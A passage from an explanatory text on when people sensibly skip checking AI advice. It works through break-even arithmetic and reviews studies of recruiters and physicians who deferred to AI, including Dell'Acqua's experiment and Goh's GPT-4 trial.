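If she has a deadline, she may not have time for every worthwhile check, so she should start with the ones that save the most time per minute spent. The notice period has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the hour's reading saves 1.8 hours on average, or 1.8 minutes for every minute spent. Suppose the renewal date has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but a mistake there would take eight hours to fix. If she can look it up in five minutes, with a 95% chance of catching a mistake, that check saves about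 23 minutes on average, or 4.6 for every minute spent. With five minutes left before noon, she should look up the renewal date, even though the notice period is more likely to be wrong.

### A lapse or a sensible economy

Under the break-even rule, a person who misses an AI error may have reasonably skipped the check to save effort, though people who study human oversight of AI often treat such an error as a lapse. Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this choice to skip checks in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on recruiters before chatbots came into wide use.

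In the model, a recruiter can follow the AI's advice or investigate, at a cost, and learn for certain whether a candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1, and she investigates only if the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of investigating. Suppose that cost is 0.10. If the AI is 85% sure, she investigates and is always right, which leaves her with 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If a better AI is 92% sure, she follows its advice and gets 0.92 on average. The better AI makes her slightly better off, but the share of her decisions that are right falls from 100% to 92%.

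Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on the candidates' mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one right about 75% of the time, and all knew how accurate theirs was. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically and made less accurate decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with an AI that was always right they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, presumably because they overruled it.

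A better AI can make people careless enough to cancel its advantage, but it does not always do so. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. A popular book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration* claims that they also did worse than recruiters with no AI, which is a stronger claim than the finding Dell'Acqua puts forward. Agarwal and colleagues found a much smaller loss of effort among their fact-checkers and concluded that it was too small to justify hiding the AI's predictions.

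Goh and colleagues' trial gives some support to the view that deferring to AI can be sensible. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians took part, with a median score of 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access might have scored higher if they had followed it more, though they may not have got the same answers from it as the researchers did.

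The planted-error trials are less clear evidence of lapses than they first seem. The physicians had training and time, and could have spotted the errors, but they didn't know that half of the recommendations they received contained errors. If they thought ChatGPT was wrong in perhaps one case in twenty, many checks would have seemed a waste of time. The same defence, with the same limits, applies to the people who copied an AI's answers about films.

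If doctors miss AI errors because they are inattentive, they need reminders to stay alert, but if they misjudge the chance of error, they need better information about it. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial supplied this information and improved diagnoses among physicians already trained in AI. This result fits misjudgment better than inattention, though a red light also attracts attention, and the trial did not separate the two effects.

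Checking less may also be sensible for the worker and bad for everyone else. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, but an employer who turned away a good candidate would lose far more. The office worker may likewise consider only the awkward afternoon she would have if "90 days" proved wrong. Suppose the error would take up one hour of her time and a hundred hours of the company's. Then an hour spent checking the contract can never save her more time than it takes, however doubtful the chatbot sounds, but it saves the company time on average once the chance of error exceeds 1.1%.
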